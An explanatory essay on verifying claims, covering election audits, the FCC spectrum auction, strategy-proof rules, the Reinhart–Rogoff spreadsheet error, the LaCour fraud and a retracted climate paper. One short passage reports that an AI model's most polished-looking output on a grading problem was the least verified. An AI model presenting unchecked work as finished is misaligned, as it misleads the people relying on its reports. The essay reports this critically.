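Colorado passed a law requiring risk-limiting audits in 2009 and held the first one in November 2017, after delays in developing the technology, according to CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022). Officials audited ballots across the state, but only in contests confined to one county, according to *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (Lindeman, McBurnett and colleagues, 2018). A county can't audit a governor's race by itself, because the margin depends on votes from the whole state. Officials also didn't yet have an efficient way to audit counties that had ballot records together with counties that didn't.

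By 2024 the audit included statewide contests and one contest in each county. The Colorado Department of State's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2024) reports that no audit since 2017 had found a discrepancy caused by a fault in the voting system. The department is judging its own elections, but the draw of ballots is public and anyone can check it.

Critics in Colorado object that officials choose which contests to audit and don't always choose the closest ones. Gonzalez (2026), a county official, replies in *Colorado’s election audits are built on math, not politics* that the risk limit is the same however close the race is, and that every sampled ballot also shows votes in all the other contests. She is right about the audited contests. But a sample of 62 ballots that can confirm the result of a race with a 10 percent margin is far too small for one with a 1 percent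 margin, so the critics' objection holds for close races that officials don't audit.

Georgia's first statewide audit covered the 2020 presidential election, in which Joe Biden led Donald Trump by about 12,000 votes out of 5 million, or roughly a quarter of a percent. At that margin, ballot polling would require about a million ballots on average. Ballot comparison would require about 2,500, but Stark notes that few jurisdictions have the records to do it. Georgia's officials counted all 5 million ballots by hand, and Biden still won.

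No state required these audits in 2012, but they have continued to spread. Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) reports that Texas began its first statewide audit in November 2026, for a US Senate race with a margin of nearly 1.2 million votes out of about 10 million. At that margin, a ballot-polling audit would need to sample about 420 ballots. Texas Border Business' *Texas Secretary of State Begins Mandated Election Audits Following Nov. 3 Vote* (2026) mentions similar audits in 16 other states. Colorado also audited and certified its November results, from more than 2.7 million ballots, that month.

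### Whether the paper is right

The risk limit is defined relative to the outcome that a full hand count of the paper ballots would show. If those ballots are wrong, the hand count will be wrong too. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to establish first that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots, since otherwise the audit "might be mere theater".

Guarding the boxes isn't enough if the ballots were wrong before they went in. Some voters use ballot-marking devices, which are computers that take their choices, usually by touchscreen, and print the ballot. Suppose hacked devices printed "yes" for 5,001 people in the referendum who chose "no". The subsidy would really have lost by 50,001 votes to 49,999, but every ballot would match its record, and a full hand count would confirm the 55,000 to 45,000 result.

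Appel and colleagues argue that no audit can solve this problem. Only the voter knows what they chose, most voters don't check the printout, and those who do often miss errors. If one in twenty of the 5,001 noticed, about 250 people would complain. None could prove the device was at fault, because nobody else saw the screen, and officials couldn't tell whether the device had been hacked or the voter had pressed the wrong button. Even if officials believed the complaints, they couldn't correct the other ballots.

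The paper calls a voting system "contestable" if a wrong outcome caused by faulty software can always produce public evidence that something is wrong, and "defensible" if officials can produce convincing public evidence for a right outcome. Appel and colleagues conclude that ballot-marking devices are neither, and that anyone who can mark a ballot with a pen should do so. Testing the devices doesn't seem to solve the problem. According to *They may look and look, yet not see* (2019), voters can interact with a device in so many ways that there would be no hope of finding an outcome-changing fault through random tests.

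Defenders of ballot-marking devices reply that the machines offer large text, headphones and several languages while still leaving a paper record. CDT (2022), a digital rights organisation, notes that federal law requires private and independent voting, which some advocacy groups think the devices can provide. Printed ballots may also be easier to read. When Georgia checked images of all 4.2 million ballots from November 2026, it found discrepancies in 204, only 14 of them from ballot-marking devices, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). But this check only shows that the scanners read the printouts correctly, and a printout with the wrong name would also pass it.

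Verified Voting (2020), an election-security group, takes a middle position. It would let every voter choose between a pen and a device, and make sure that enough people use the devices, for instance by having every twentieth voter do so. In the referendum, that would be 5,000 ballots. Even if the devices misprinted all of them, the lead would change by at most 10,000 votes, so misprints could not reverse a result with a wider margin. They could reverse much wider margins if nearly everyone used a device.

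## A spectrum auction whose rules and results could be checked

An election audit only has to check the count, because hardly anyone disputes the rule that the side with more votes wins. In a complicated auction the rules need checking too, because a badly designed rule can reward bidders for lying about what they want. Both the rules and the results needed checking in the "incentive auction" of 2016–17, in which the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) bought airwaves from television stations and sold them to mobile phone companies.

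The auction raised $19.8 billion. Of this, $10.05 billion went to television stations and more than $7 billion to the US Treasury, according to *Incentive Auction Closes*, on Paul Milgrom's website. Milgrom, an economist, led the team that designed the auction. FCC figures published by Cablefax list 175 winning stations and show that the largest payment to a station was $304 million.

A phone network works best on the same block of frequencies across the country, so a single station in the middle of the block could have held out for a very high price. A 2012 law prevented this by guaranteeing each station a channel, but not necessarily its current one. If a station asked too much, the FCC could move it to another channel and buy out one of its neighbours instead.

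The FCC first tried to clear 21 channels. *Economics and computer science of a radio spectrum reallocation* (Leyton-Brown, Milgrom and Segal, 2017) reports that the stations' prices came to $86.4 billion, while the phone companies offered $23.5 billion. The FCC lowered its target three times before the offers covered the cost, and then cleared 14 channels.

### Checking a channel assignment

Every station that stayed on the air needed a channel on which it wouldn't interfere with its neighbours. Finding these channels is a version of graph colouring. Each station is a dot, and a line joins any two stations that would interfere on the same channel. Each colour stands for a channel, and the task is to colour the dots so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. If three stations lie along a road and only neighbours interfere, two channels are enough, because the stations at either end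 can share one.

The real map had 2,990 stations in the US and Canada and about 2.6 million constraints (Newman, Fréchette and Leyton-Brown, 2017, *Deep Optimization for Spectrum Repacking*). Each constraint forbids one combination, such as station A on channel 20 together with station B on channel 21. To check a proposed assignment, a computer confirms that it violates none of the constraints. The FCC published the constraints, so outsiders can run the same check. Finding an assignment is much harder, because the problem is NP-complete.

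The check is this easy partly because the FCC simplified the question. Measuring the interference viewers would suffer under a single assignment takes days of computer time. The FCC instead counted an assignment as acceptable if no single station disturbed more than 0.5 percent of another station's audience, so stations could be tested two at a time. Under this rule, ten neighbours could each disturb 0.4 percent of a station's audience, and together up to 4 percent. Leyton-Brown and colleagues say that in simulations the total was never much above 0.5 percent, but readers can't confirm this from the list of constraints.

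Confirming that no assignment exists is harder. Three stations that all interfere with one another clearly can't fit into two channels, but, as with the cheapest timetable, no known kind of short certificate covers every case.

### When the solver ran out of time

The FCC bought licences by lowering its offers step by step. A station could refuse any new offer and stay on the air, so before each reduction the FCC had to check that it could still find that station a channel. *Clock Auctions and Radio Spectrum Reallocation* (Milgrom and Segal, 2019) puts the number of these checks at about 75,000. Most were easy, but the FCC wanted at least two rounds of offers a day, so its software had only a minute for each check.

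The software, SATFC, ran eight search methods in parallel. Newman and colleagues tested it on 10,000 of the harder cases from simulated auctions. It found a workable assignment in 9,482 of them, proved that none existed in 121, and ran out of time on the other 397. The best ready-made program solved about 80 percent of the same cases.

Whenever SATFC ran out of time, the FCC treated the case as impossible and stopped lowering that station's price. If a workable assignment existed, the FCC might pay the station more than necessary, but it never promised a channel it couldn't provide. This is a strict check in the earlier sense, since no unworkable assignment can pass.

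Unsettled cases could have cost a lot. Newman and colleagues also simulated national auctions with a simple program that tried to fit each station in without moving any of the others. It settled 98.0 percent of all cases, counting the easy ones, while SATFC settled 99.9 percent. Yet the auctions using the simple program paid stations about 3.5 times as much in total, a difference of $5.1 billion.

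Outsiders can confirm that the final assignment works, but not that the FCC bought the ideal set of stations, meaning the set worth the least to its owners. Milgrom and Segal could compute the ideal set in simulations of 202 stations around New York, though it took an average of more than 90 days of processor time. The stations that the FCC's method bought in those simulations were worth an average of 5 percent more than the ideal set. Nobody has managed the same computation for the whole country, so the real auction's result can't be compared with the ideal.

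### Why honest bidding pays in a second-price auction

A rule is strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting their preferences. The claim that a rule is strategy-proof covers every possible bidder and every set of rival bids, but a proof can sometimes confirm it, and the best-known such proof is short.

Suppose the city sells a disused bus depot by sealed bids. The highest bidder gets the depot but pays only the second-highest bid. You value the depot at $10 million. The table shows how much you would gain from three bids.

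| Highest rival bid | You bid $7m | You bid $10m | You bid $13m |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6m | $4m | $4m | $4m |
| $8m | $0 | $2m | $2m |
| $12m | $0 | $0 | –$2m |

The honest bid does at least as well as the others in every row. To see that this always holds, let v be what the depot is worth to you and r the highest rival bid. If you win, you gain v − r, whatever you bid. Your bid only decides whether you win. You want to win when r is below v and lose when r is above v, and bidding v does both. If r equals v, you gain nothing whether you win or lose. The argument covers any number of rivals and any bids they make, honest or not, and a reader can check it in a minute or two.

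The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction extends this rule to auctions as complicated as the FCC's. Honest bidding is still optimal, but the prices are much harder to compute. To price one station, the FCC would have had to find the highest total value the other stations could keep if that station went off the air, find the highest total they could keep if it stayed on, and pay the difference. Milgrom and Segal point out that with 2,000 stations, a 1 percent error in one of these totals is 20 times the value of an average station.

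The proof that honest bidding is optimal assumes that the prices are correct. The stations could not have checked the prices, because they lacked the computing power and the law kept the other bids secret. Leyton-Brown and colleagues worried that small broadcasters would shade their bids or not take part.

### A price that can only fall

The FCC used a descending clock instead. Suppose four stations in a town all interfere with one another, and there is room for only two. The stations are worth $20 million, $40 million, $60 million and $90 million to their owners, and the FCC starts by offering each $150 million. As the price falls, the $90 million station refuses first and keeps a channel. The $60 million station refuses next and takes the other channel. No channel is left for the remaining two, so their price stops at $60 million and the FCC pays each owner that amount. In the real auction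 the FCC offered more to stations that reached more people or interfered with more neighbours, but the procedure was otherwise similar.

When the offer is $70 million, the owner of the $40 million station gains nothing by leaving and can't do worse by staying, because the owner can still leave if the price falls below $40 million. Once the offer is $35 million, staying can only lead to selling at a loss or leaving later with no gain. The owner needs to know only that the price never rises and that an owner can leave whenever it falls, not what the other stations are worth or how the FCC sets its prices.

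Milgrom and Segal explain why this is so easy to see with a definition by the economist Shengwu Li. A strategy is "obviously dominant" if, at any point where you might depart from it, the best possible result of departing is no better than the worst possible result of sticking to it. Here both results are zero. In the sealed-bid depot sale, bidding $13 million might win the depot for $1 million, while bidding an honest $10 million might win nothing. You have to compare the two bids against the same rival bid to see that the honest one is better. Milgrom and Segal cite laboratory experiments in which people often bid dishonestly in sealed second-price auctions but honestly in the equivalent auction with an open, rising price.

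The clock auction's guarantee that honest bidding is an owner's best strategy also holds when the solver fails. If SATFC runs out of time while checking a station, that station's price stops falling.

In the real auction, a station could also accept a smaller payment to move to a less desirable band of channels, and 30 of the 175 winners did so. *Artificial Intelligence and Market Design* acknowledges that with this option, stations no longer had an obviously dominant strategy. The FCC published the bids two years later. Only 52 percent of bids to move to the lowest band had succeeded, and 13 percent of bids to move to the band above it. A station might therefore have gained by asking to move earlier than its true preferences suggested.

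### Boston's old school assignment

One example is enough to show that families could manipulate the rule Boston's public schools used to assign places until 2005. Each school first admitted children who had ranked it first, using priorities such as living nearby to choose among them. Those assignments were final, and only the remaining places went to children who had ranked the school second.

Suppose North, Park and Hill have one place each. Ana and Ben both prefer North, then Park, then Hill, while Cal prefers Park, then North, then Hill. Ben has top priority at North, and Ana has top priority at Park. If everyone ranks the schools honestly, North takes Ben and Park takes Cal, the only child who ranked it first. Ana ends up at Hill, her last choice. If she had falsely ranked Park first, she would have got in ahead of Cal because of her priority.

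A parent can check this example with pencil and paper, and it refutes the claim that honesty is always best. It doesn't show how many families in Boston could have gained by lying, which would take data on what they really wanted.

Boston switched to a version of deferred acceptance, a procedure devised by David Gale and Lloyd Shapley in which every place is provisional until the end. When North turns Ana down, she applies to Park, which drops Cal to take her. Cal then applies to North, which keeps Ben, so Cal ends up at Hill. Ana gets Park without lying, and a general proof shows that no child can gain by misreporting preferences under this procedure. Milgrom and Segal place the FCC's clock auction in the same family, because a refusal is final but no sale is made until the end.

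### Checking that a matching is stable

Even when everyone ranked schools honestly, the result under Boston's old rule had another flaw. Ana preferred Park to her own school and had higher priority there than the child it had admitted. A matching is stable if no child and school form such a pair. Finding one pair shows that a matching is unstable, but confirming that it is stable means ruling out every pair. With 1,000 children and 1,000 single-place schools, there could be a million pairs to check.

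In the worst case, no shortcut does much better than looking at each pair separately. *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* (Gonczarowski et al., 2014) considers n people on each side, each of whom knows only their own preferences. It shows that finding a stable matching can require them to exchange a number of bits proportional to n². Telling whether a proposed matching is stable or far from stable can take about as many.

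*On The Communication Complexity of Finding an (Approximate) Stable Marriage* (Ostrovsky and Rosenbaum, 2014) proves that the n² bound holds even for procedures that include a certificate. Gale and Shapley's procedure finds a stable matching with only slightly more communication than that. Confirming that a matching is stable therefore takes nearly as much communication as finding one, although two names may be enough to refute a wrong answer.

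These results measure the number of messages exchanged, not computing time. A school office that already has everyone's rankings in one file can check a million pairs almost instantly. Most of the work was collecting the rankings, which the office had to do anyway to assign the places.

### Rules proposed by AI

Language models can now write rules of this kind, which makes it more important to check them. *Large Language Models for Multi-Facility Location Mechanism Design* (2025) describes a rule that a language model wrote for five people, which places two facilities along a line based on where people report they are. Nobody could gain by lying when there were five people, but the researchers then used a single example to show that someone could when there were six.

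The example can be pictured as placing two bus stops on a street 1,300 metres long. Six residents live at 0, 100, 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 metres, and the rule gives the first three residents five times as much weight as the others. It splits the residents into a left half and a right half and puts a stop at the weighted median of each, the point with half the weight on either side. If everyone reports their location honestly, the stops go to 100 and 1,200 metres, and the third resident walks 200 metres. If that resident claims to live at 1,150 metres, they join the right half and outweigh the other two residents there. The second stop moves to 1,150 metres, and the walk shrinks to 150 metres.

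The researchers could find this flaw because the language model had written the rule as readable code. They note that there would be no way to verify how a neural network with an equally good test record behaves on new cases.

Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, had already asked why participants should believe that a rule is strategy-proof. They propose allowing only rules written in a form that a computer can check efficiently. The best rule may not have such a form, so they also ask how much worse the checkable rules are. *An Interpretable Automated Mechanism Design Framework with Large Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to rules written by AI. A separate step alters any rule that breaks a requirement such as strategy-proofness, which usually makes the rule perform somewhat worse.

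A stronger option is a proof assistant, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses one called Lean to check results about programs that can read each other's code. No one seems to have published a case yet in which an AI system proposed an auction or assignment rule and a proof assistant certified it as strategy-proof, although there is no obvious obstacle.

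Without that kind of check, a well-written proof can be misleading. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a researcher had the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 work on a grading system that students could manipulate. In one version, a second model tried to break its results. The output that looked most finished was the least verified. This was one person's work on one problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

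### Owners of several stations

Even a proof that has been checked covers only bidders who fit its assumptions. The proof for the FCC's clock auction assumes that each bidder has one station to sell, but many owners had more than one.

In the town with four stations, one company might own the two cheapest. If it bids honestly, it sells both at $60 million, gaining $40 million on one and $20 million on the other. If it instead keeps the $40 million station out of the auction, that station needs one of the two channels, and the $90 million station takes the other when the price falls to $90 million. The remaining two stations sell at that price. The company gains $70 million on its cheapest station instead of a total of $60 million on both, and the FCC pays $180 million instead of $120 million. The independent owner of the $60 million station also profits, without doing anything dishonest.

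Milgrom and Segal knew that their proof didn't cover such owners. They had mainly wanted to attract small broadcasters, most of whom would sell at most one station in any market. They say the problem grew after the design was largely complete, as investors bought up stations. Microeconomic Insights' *Ownership concentration and strategic supply reduction* reports that three private equity firms bought 48 stations for at least $380 million between 2011 and 2015. The firms sold only 19 in the auction and another 26 soon afterwards, mostly at a loss. This makes sense if they held some stations back to raise the price of the rest, but it would be an odd way to profit from simply reselling them.

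Doraszelski, Seim and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Concentration and Strategic Supply Reduction*, estimate how much this could have cost. They worked out what each station was worth as a business, then simulated the auction twice, once with all owners bidding honestly and once with owners free to hold stations back. Holding back raised the total paid to stations by 13.5 percent when the target was 14 channels, and by 42.4 percent when it was 21. As a group, owners of a single station gained almost as much as the owners who withheld stations.

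These percentages are much harder to check than the channel assignment. Nobody can observe the same auction with every station separately owned, so both figures depend on the estimated values and on how the simulation simplifies the bidding. The simulation also predicts much lower payments than the FCC made. Doraszelski and colleagues attribute much of the gap to cautious assumptions, such as that every eligible station takes part, and conclude that they have probably understated the effect. The published bids help only a little, because they usually give only a wide range for what a station was worth to its owner.

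Doraszelski and colleagues suggest a rule against holding back only the stations unlikely to earn large payments. In their simulations the rule removes 71 to 89 percent of the extra cost, though they aren't sure it would survive a legal challenge.

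## The debt and growth spreadsheet, and other errors found at a desk

Simulations like the one of station owners depend on assumptions that outsiders can dispute but rarely settle. An estimate can also be wrong simply because somebody made an arithmetic mistake. Outsiders can find such mistakes without collecting new data. The best-known one in economics is a spreadsheet formula that stopped five rows too early.

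By 2010 many governments had borrowed heavily to get through the financial crisis, and politicians were arguing about austerity (spending cuts and tax rises to reduce debt). In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, the economists Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) took data on 20 rich countries from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by the ratio of public debt to gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produced that year. Growth averaged about 3 to 4 percent a year in the three lower groups and −0.1 percent in the top group, where debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP.

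Supporters of austerity made heavy use of this result. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, report that the 2013 budget plan proposed by Paul Ryan, a Republican congressman, called it "conclusive" and cited no other evidence on debt and growth. George Osborne, who ran the British treasury, and Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, also cited it often. Reinhart and Rogoff themselves seem to have been more cautious. Their statement *Debt and growth*, on Reinhart's website, quotes a press article in which they say that governments must deal with the debt, "but not too fast".

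### Getting hold of the calculation

Reinhart and Rogoff had posted their historical data online, country by country. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and his co-authors at the University of Massachusetts tried to reproduce the averages from this data and couldn't, because the files didn't show which series, years and methods the paper had used. They asked for the working spreadsheet and received it on 4 April 2013. Eleven days later they posted a draft in which average growth for countries with debt above 90 percent of GDP was 2.2 percent.

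Reinhart and Rogoff call it slanderous to say that they didn't share their data. They had shared the data, but the critics also needed the calculation. With it, the critics could match the published figures closely and then change one step at a time.

### Where the 2.3 points went

Three things account for nearly all of the gap between −0.1 and 2.2 percent.

The first error is in the formula, which averaged rows 30 to 44 of the spreadsheet instead of rows 30 to 49 and so dropped Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Austria and Denmark never had debt above 90 percent in this period, so the top group lost only Australia, Belgium and Canada. Belgium mattered most, with 25 years in the group and average growth of 2.6 percent.

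The spreadsheet also left out 14 years of high debt just after the Second World War: 1946–50 for Australia and Canada, and 1946–49 for New Zealand. New Zealand's economy grew by 7.7, 11.9 and 10.8 percent in three of its four missing years and shrank by 9.9 percent in the other. The country's only remaining year in the top debt group was 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6 percent.

Finally, Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years first and then averaged the countries, so a country with one year in the group counted as much as a country with nineteen. The United Kingdom had nineteen such years, with average growth of 2.4 percent. Taking only these two countries, the two methods give:

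- by country: (2.4 − 7.6) / 2 = −2.6 percent
- by year: (19 × 2.4 − 7.6) / 20 = 1.9 percent

Herndon and colleagues recomputed the average for the top group with every combination of the three:

| What the calculation includes | Average growth above 90% debt |
|---|---|
| None of the three | 2.2% |
| Formula error only | 1.9% |
| Omitted years only | 1.9% |
| Country weighting only | 1.9% |
| Formula error and omitted years | 1.7% |
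| Formula error and country weighting | 1.4% |
| Omitted years and country weighting | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |

The last tenth of a point comes from a copying slip that turned New Zealand's −7.6 into −7.9.

Each of the three lowers the average by only 0.3 points on its own, but together they lower it by 2.2. Most of the extra drop comes from combining the omitted years with the country weighting. Leaving out the good years leaves only 1951 for New Zealand, which changes its average from 2.6 percent to −7.6 percent. This hardly matters if every year counts equally, because 1951 is one year among 96. But if every country counts equally, New Zealand makes up an eighth of the result, or a seventh once the formula has dropped Belgium.

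So no single number measures how much each of the three contributed. Correcting only the formula would have raised the published figure to 0.3 percent, while correcting only the weighting would have raised it to 1.7 percent. One fair way to divide the 2.2 points is to make the three corrections in each of the six possible orders and average each one's effect. By this method, the famous formula error accounts for only about 0.3 points, compared with 0.9 for the omitted years and 1.0 for the weighting.

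### Which of these were mistakes

The formula and the copying slip were plainly errors, and Reinhart and Rogoff soon acknowledged the spreadsheet error.

The weighting was a choice, and there are arguments for both methods. Growth in one year tends to resemble growth in the next, so nineteen British years are not nineteen independent pieces of evidence. Herndon and colleagues grant this, but object that the paper never explained why New Zealand's one year should count as much as Britain's nineteen. Country weighting also changes the result little by itself, giving average growth of 1.9 percent when all the data are included.

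The omitted years are harder to classify, because a spreadsheet can show that years are missing but not why. In their 2010 article, Reinhart and Rogoff remark that the years of high debt and high growth in Australia and New Zealand cluster just after the war, but they don't say that their calculation leaves any out. The calculation includes the same postwar years for the United States, whose economy shrank in three of the four. Herndon and colleagues call the omission "selective exclusion" and say that Reinhart and Rogoff never explained it.

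In their reply, Reinhart and Rogoff denied that their weighting was unconventional. They also said that they had always relied more on medians, which extreme years affect less, and that in public they had only ever claimed a difference of about 1 percentage point. But the medians came from the same spreadsheet. As first published, median growth fell from 2.9 percent in the 60–90 percent group to 1.6 percent in the top group, a drop of 1.3 points. Their own correction, posted in May 2013, kept the country weighting and restored the missing data, which reduced the drop to 0.4 points. The critics' preferred weighting gives a drop of 0.6 points, so the choice of weighting makes little difference to the medians.

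### An error visible in print

Readers could also see signs of the formula error in the published article, without the spreadsheet. The article has a table of growth rates going back as far as 1790, with a row for each country and an average at the bottom. Fourteen countries have figures for debt above 90 percent. Those figures average 2.0 percent, but the printed average is 1.7. Without the first five countries in alphabetical order, the average is 1.7.

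A reader with a pocket calculator could have noticed the mismatch in 2010, though finding its cause would have taken some luck. The reader couldn't have checked the −0.1 percent figure this way, because the article doesn't list the country averages for 1946–2009.

### Which came first, the debt or the slow growth

Correcting the arithmetic removed the collapse in growth at 90 percent, but not the whole difference. By the critics' figures, growth averaged 3.2 percent when debt was between 60 and 90 percent of GDP, and 2.2 percent when it was higher. When they split the top group, growth was 2.4 percent for debt between 90 and 120 percent of GDP and 1.6 percent beyond that. Growth seems to decline gradually as debt rises, rather than drop sharply at 90 percent.

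The slope could exist even if debt did no harm, because slow growth raises the debt ratio. Suppose a country owes $86 billion and has a GDP of $100 billion. If a recession cuts GDP to $95 billion, the ratio rises from 86 to 90.5 percent without any new borrowing. In practice the government will also borrow more, because it collects less tax and pays more in unemployment benefits. The recession year then counts in the highest-debt group and lowers that group's average growth.

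Sometimes a third event causes both high debt and low growth. The American economy shrank by 10.9 percent in 1946, when debt was 121 percent of GDP. The government had borrowed to fight the Second World War, and output fell as the country demobilised.

In their conclusion, Reinhart and Rogoff write only that high debt is "associated with" lower growth, though elsewhere in the article they refer to "the nonlinear effect of debt on growth". Herndon and colleagues were checking a calculation, so they kept the original assumption that debt affects growth. Both sides could have agreed on every cell of the spreadsheet and still disagreed about whether a government should cut its debt.

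Reinhart, Reinhart and Rogoff (2012), in *Debt Overhangs*, had already tried a somewhat better test. They looked only at periods when debt stayed above 90 percent of GDP for at least five years, and found growth more than 1 percentage point lower than at other times. A single recession can't easily produce that pattern, but a long slump could. Japan's debt exceeded 90 percent of GDP throughout 1999–2009 while its economy grew by 0.7 percent a year, and we can't tell from these two numbers alone whether the debt slowed growth or slow growth raised the debt.

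### A mean that cannot exist

A reader can detect some errors from a single line of a published paper. Suppose a psychologist asks 28 people to rate their mood from 1 to 7 in whole numbers, and reports a mean of 5.19. The answers must add up to a whole number. A total of 145 gives a mean of 145/28, or 5.18, and a total of 146 gives 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the report contains a mistake.

This is the GRIM test, short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". It requires only the mean, the number of people, and the number of questions averaged. With 28 people and one question, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so a mean with random decimals would fail 72 percent of the time. With 100 people or more, every ending can occur, so the test can't detect errors.

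*The GRIM Test* applied the method to 260 recent articles in leading psychology journals. Only 71 of the articles reported numbers that the method could check. Of these articles, 36 contained at least one impossible mean, including 16 that contained several.

An impossible mean may have an innocent explanation. If one of the 28 people skipped the question and the other 27 gave answers totalling 140, the mean is 140/27, which rounds to 5.19. In that case, the psychologist reported the correct mean but miscounted the people who answered. Passing the check proves even less, because someone who invents 28 whole-number answers and averages them correctly will always pass.

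### The canvassing study

Catching invented answers takes a different kind of check, and three political scientists did one in a few days in May 2015. Michael LaCour and Donald Green had reported in *Science* in 2014 that a 20-minute conversation with a gay canvasser made voters feel much more warmly towards gay people, and that the change lasted more than a year. The dataset posted with the article appeared to follow 11,948 voters.

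*Irregularities in LaCour (2014)* (Broockman, Kalla and Aronow, 2015) describes how the study was discredited. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla admired the study and wanted to extend it. While planning their own experiment, they noticed that the voters' answers were oddly stable from one survey to the next, but they set their doubts aside. The original study had reported that more than 12 percent of invited voters took its survey. When Broockman and Kalla ran a pilot, the share was notably lower. On 15 May they called the survey firm they believed had done the original work, hoping to learn its methods. The firm said it had never heard of the project or of the employee they asked for.

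They went back to the posted data that day. The main measure was a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards a group from 0 to 100. Three patterns stood out:

- The first round of ratings matched those in a 2012 national survey almost exactly. Pick any score, and the share of people at or below it differed between the two by less than 1 percentage point. With other surveys, or with only the Californians from the 2012 one, the largest gap ranged from 6 to 28 points.
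- People like to answer exactly 50. In the control group of the second of the article's two experiments, 19 percent did so in the first round, but only 3 percent did in the next.
- One person in that group answered exactly 0 in the first round, and 38 did in the next.

Broockman and colleagues then tried to produce similar data. They took the ratings from the 2012 survey, added random noise from a bell curve, rounded to whole numbers, and changed anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 100 to 100. The noise spread out the ratings of 50, and the cut-off piled up ratings at 0. The result was statistically indistinguishable from the later ratings they compared it with.

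They are careful to say that no single irregularity proves the case. The simple recipe makes the evidence so convincing because it accounts for all the oddities at once. They also considered whether someone had posted the wrong file by accident, but the file reproduced one of the article's main estimates exactly. A reproduction would have counted in the study's favour here, although the data were almost certainly not what they were claimed to be.

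On 19 May, four days after the phone call, Green asked *Science* to retract the article. By then he had told the critics that LaCour had admitted falsely describing some of the data collection. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, LaCour denied the claims against him but said he lacked proof because the original data no longer existed. *Science* retracted the article on 28 May.

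The check was quick partly because of luck. The 2012 survey wasn't generally available, and the critics found a copy only because someone who had written an unrelated article had posted it. LaCour's posted file mattered even more, since without it the critics would have had nothing to compare with the survey. Posted data also help readers find more ordinary problems. *Irregularities in Perez Brower (2024)* (Adolph, Ainsley and Cansunar 2026) re-evaluates two survey experiments on how advocacy groups can draw women into politics, and reports an omitted control group and miscoding.

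### The experiment that somebody did run

Kalla and Broockman told Retraction Watch's *Science advances incrementally* (2016) that the retraction left the study's hypothesis unproven and did not disprove it.

They had been preparing to test a similar idea when they found the irregularities, and they went ahead with the test. Broockman and Kalla (2016) invited 68,378 registered voters in the Miami area to an online survey that didn't mention canvassing, and 1,825 of them (about 2.7 percent) took part. The researchers randomly assigned these people to be approached for a conversation about transgender people or for one about recycling. Canvassers reached 501 of them at their doors. The recycling conversations allowed a fair comparison, because people who open the door to a stranger may differ from those who don't.

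The conversations about transgender people took about ten minutes, and in them canvassers asked voters to recall a time when others had judged them for being different. Afterwards these voters rated transgender people about 10 points higher on the thermometer than the recycling group did. They remained more accepting in every follow-up survey, including the last one three months later.

The effect on political views was less consistent. In the first two follow-ups, the two groups supported a law against discrimination about equally. A difference appeared only once the survey defined "transgender". Broockman and Kalla had registered their reason for adding the definition before running that survey, which makes it less likely that they were searching for a wording that would produce an effect.

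Readers had good reason to ask whether these data were real. Broockman and Kalla posted their data and code, and Gabriel Lenz, a Berkeley professor, independently verified that the data had been collected.

The 2016 experiment supports the general idea behind the 2014 study, but not all of its claims. It concerned a different group of people in a different city, and it followed voters for three months instead of a year. It also took far more work than discrediting the 2014 study, which three people did in a few days with a phone call and two data files. Testing whether canvassing could work required 56 canvassers, tens of thousands of letters and months of surveys.

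## A climate damage estimate that depended on one country's data

*The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) projected that by 2049 average income worldwide would be 19 percent lower than without climate change, whatever happened to emissions in the meantime. This much-cited estimate was wrong because it included faulty data from one country. *Nature* published the article in April 2024 and retracted it in December 2025.

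The 19 percent loss is measured against what income would be without the climate damage, not against today's income. If income would otherwise rise from $100 to $180, a 19 percent loss would leave it at about $146. Worldwide, the projected loss came to $38 trillion a year, about six times the estimated cost of limiting warming to 2°C.

### From weather records to a 19 percent loss

Nobody can observe today's economy without climate change, so Kotz and colleagues relied on ordinary changes in the weather. They took output per person in 1,660 regions of 83 countries, such as American states and Chinese provinces, and estimated how much growth slowed after a region became warmer. With temperature as the only weather variable, their regression would be:

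growth this year = a₀ × (temperature change this year) + a₁ × (change last year) + … + a₁₀ × (change ten years ago) + controls + unexplained remainder

A computer finds the values of a₀ to a₁₀ that minimize the sum of the squares of the unexplained remainders. The controls allow for regions that always grow faster than others, years that were bad everywhere, and a steady upward or downward trend in each region's growth. The full version adds day-to-day swings in temperature and three measures of rainfall, and lets hot regions respond differently from cold ones.

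If the eleven numbers add up to −0.05, a degree of warming eventually leaves income about 5 percent lower. Kotz and colleagues applied their numbers to the future weather projected by 21 climate models. They repeated the projection 1,000 times, varying the climate model and the estimates, and got a "likely" range (about a two-in-three chance) of 11 to 29 percent for the loss of income.

The identification assumption is that nothing else affecting a region's growth tends to change along with its temperature. This is fairly plausible from one year to the next, since a recession can't make a summer hot. It is harder to defend the assumption that economies will respond to decades of warming as they did to small yearly changes. Kotz and colleagues acknowledge that their projection goes beyond anything in the historical data, where weather explained less than 5 percent of the variation in growth.

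In November 2024 the NGFS (2024), a network of central banks and financial supervisors, added the estimates to its climate scenarios, which banks and regulators use to think about future losses. According to Carbon Tracker's *New NGFS scenarios represent progress on climate risk implications for financial institutions*, the new scenarios showed losses of 15 percent of world GDP by 2050 and 30 percent by 2100, three times the network's earlier figures. AFP reports that the article also informed policy at the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the US government.

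### Leaving out one country at a time

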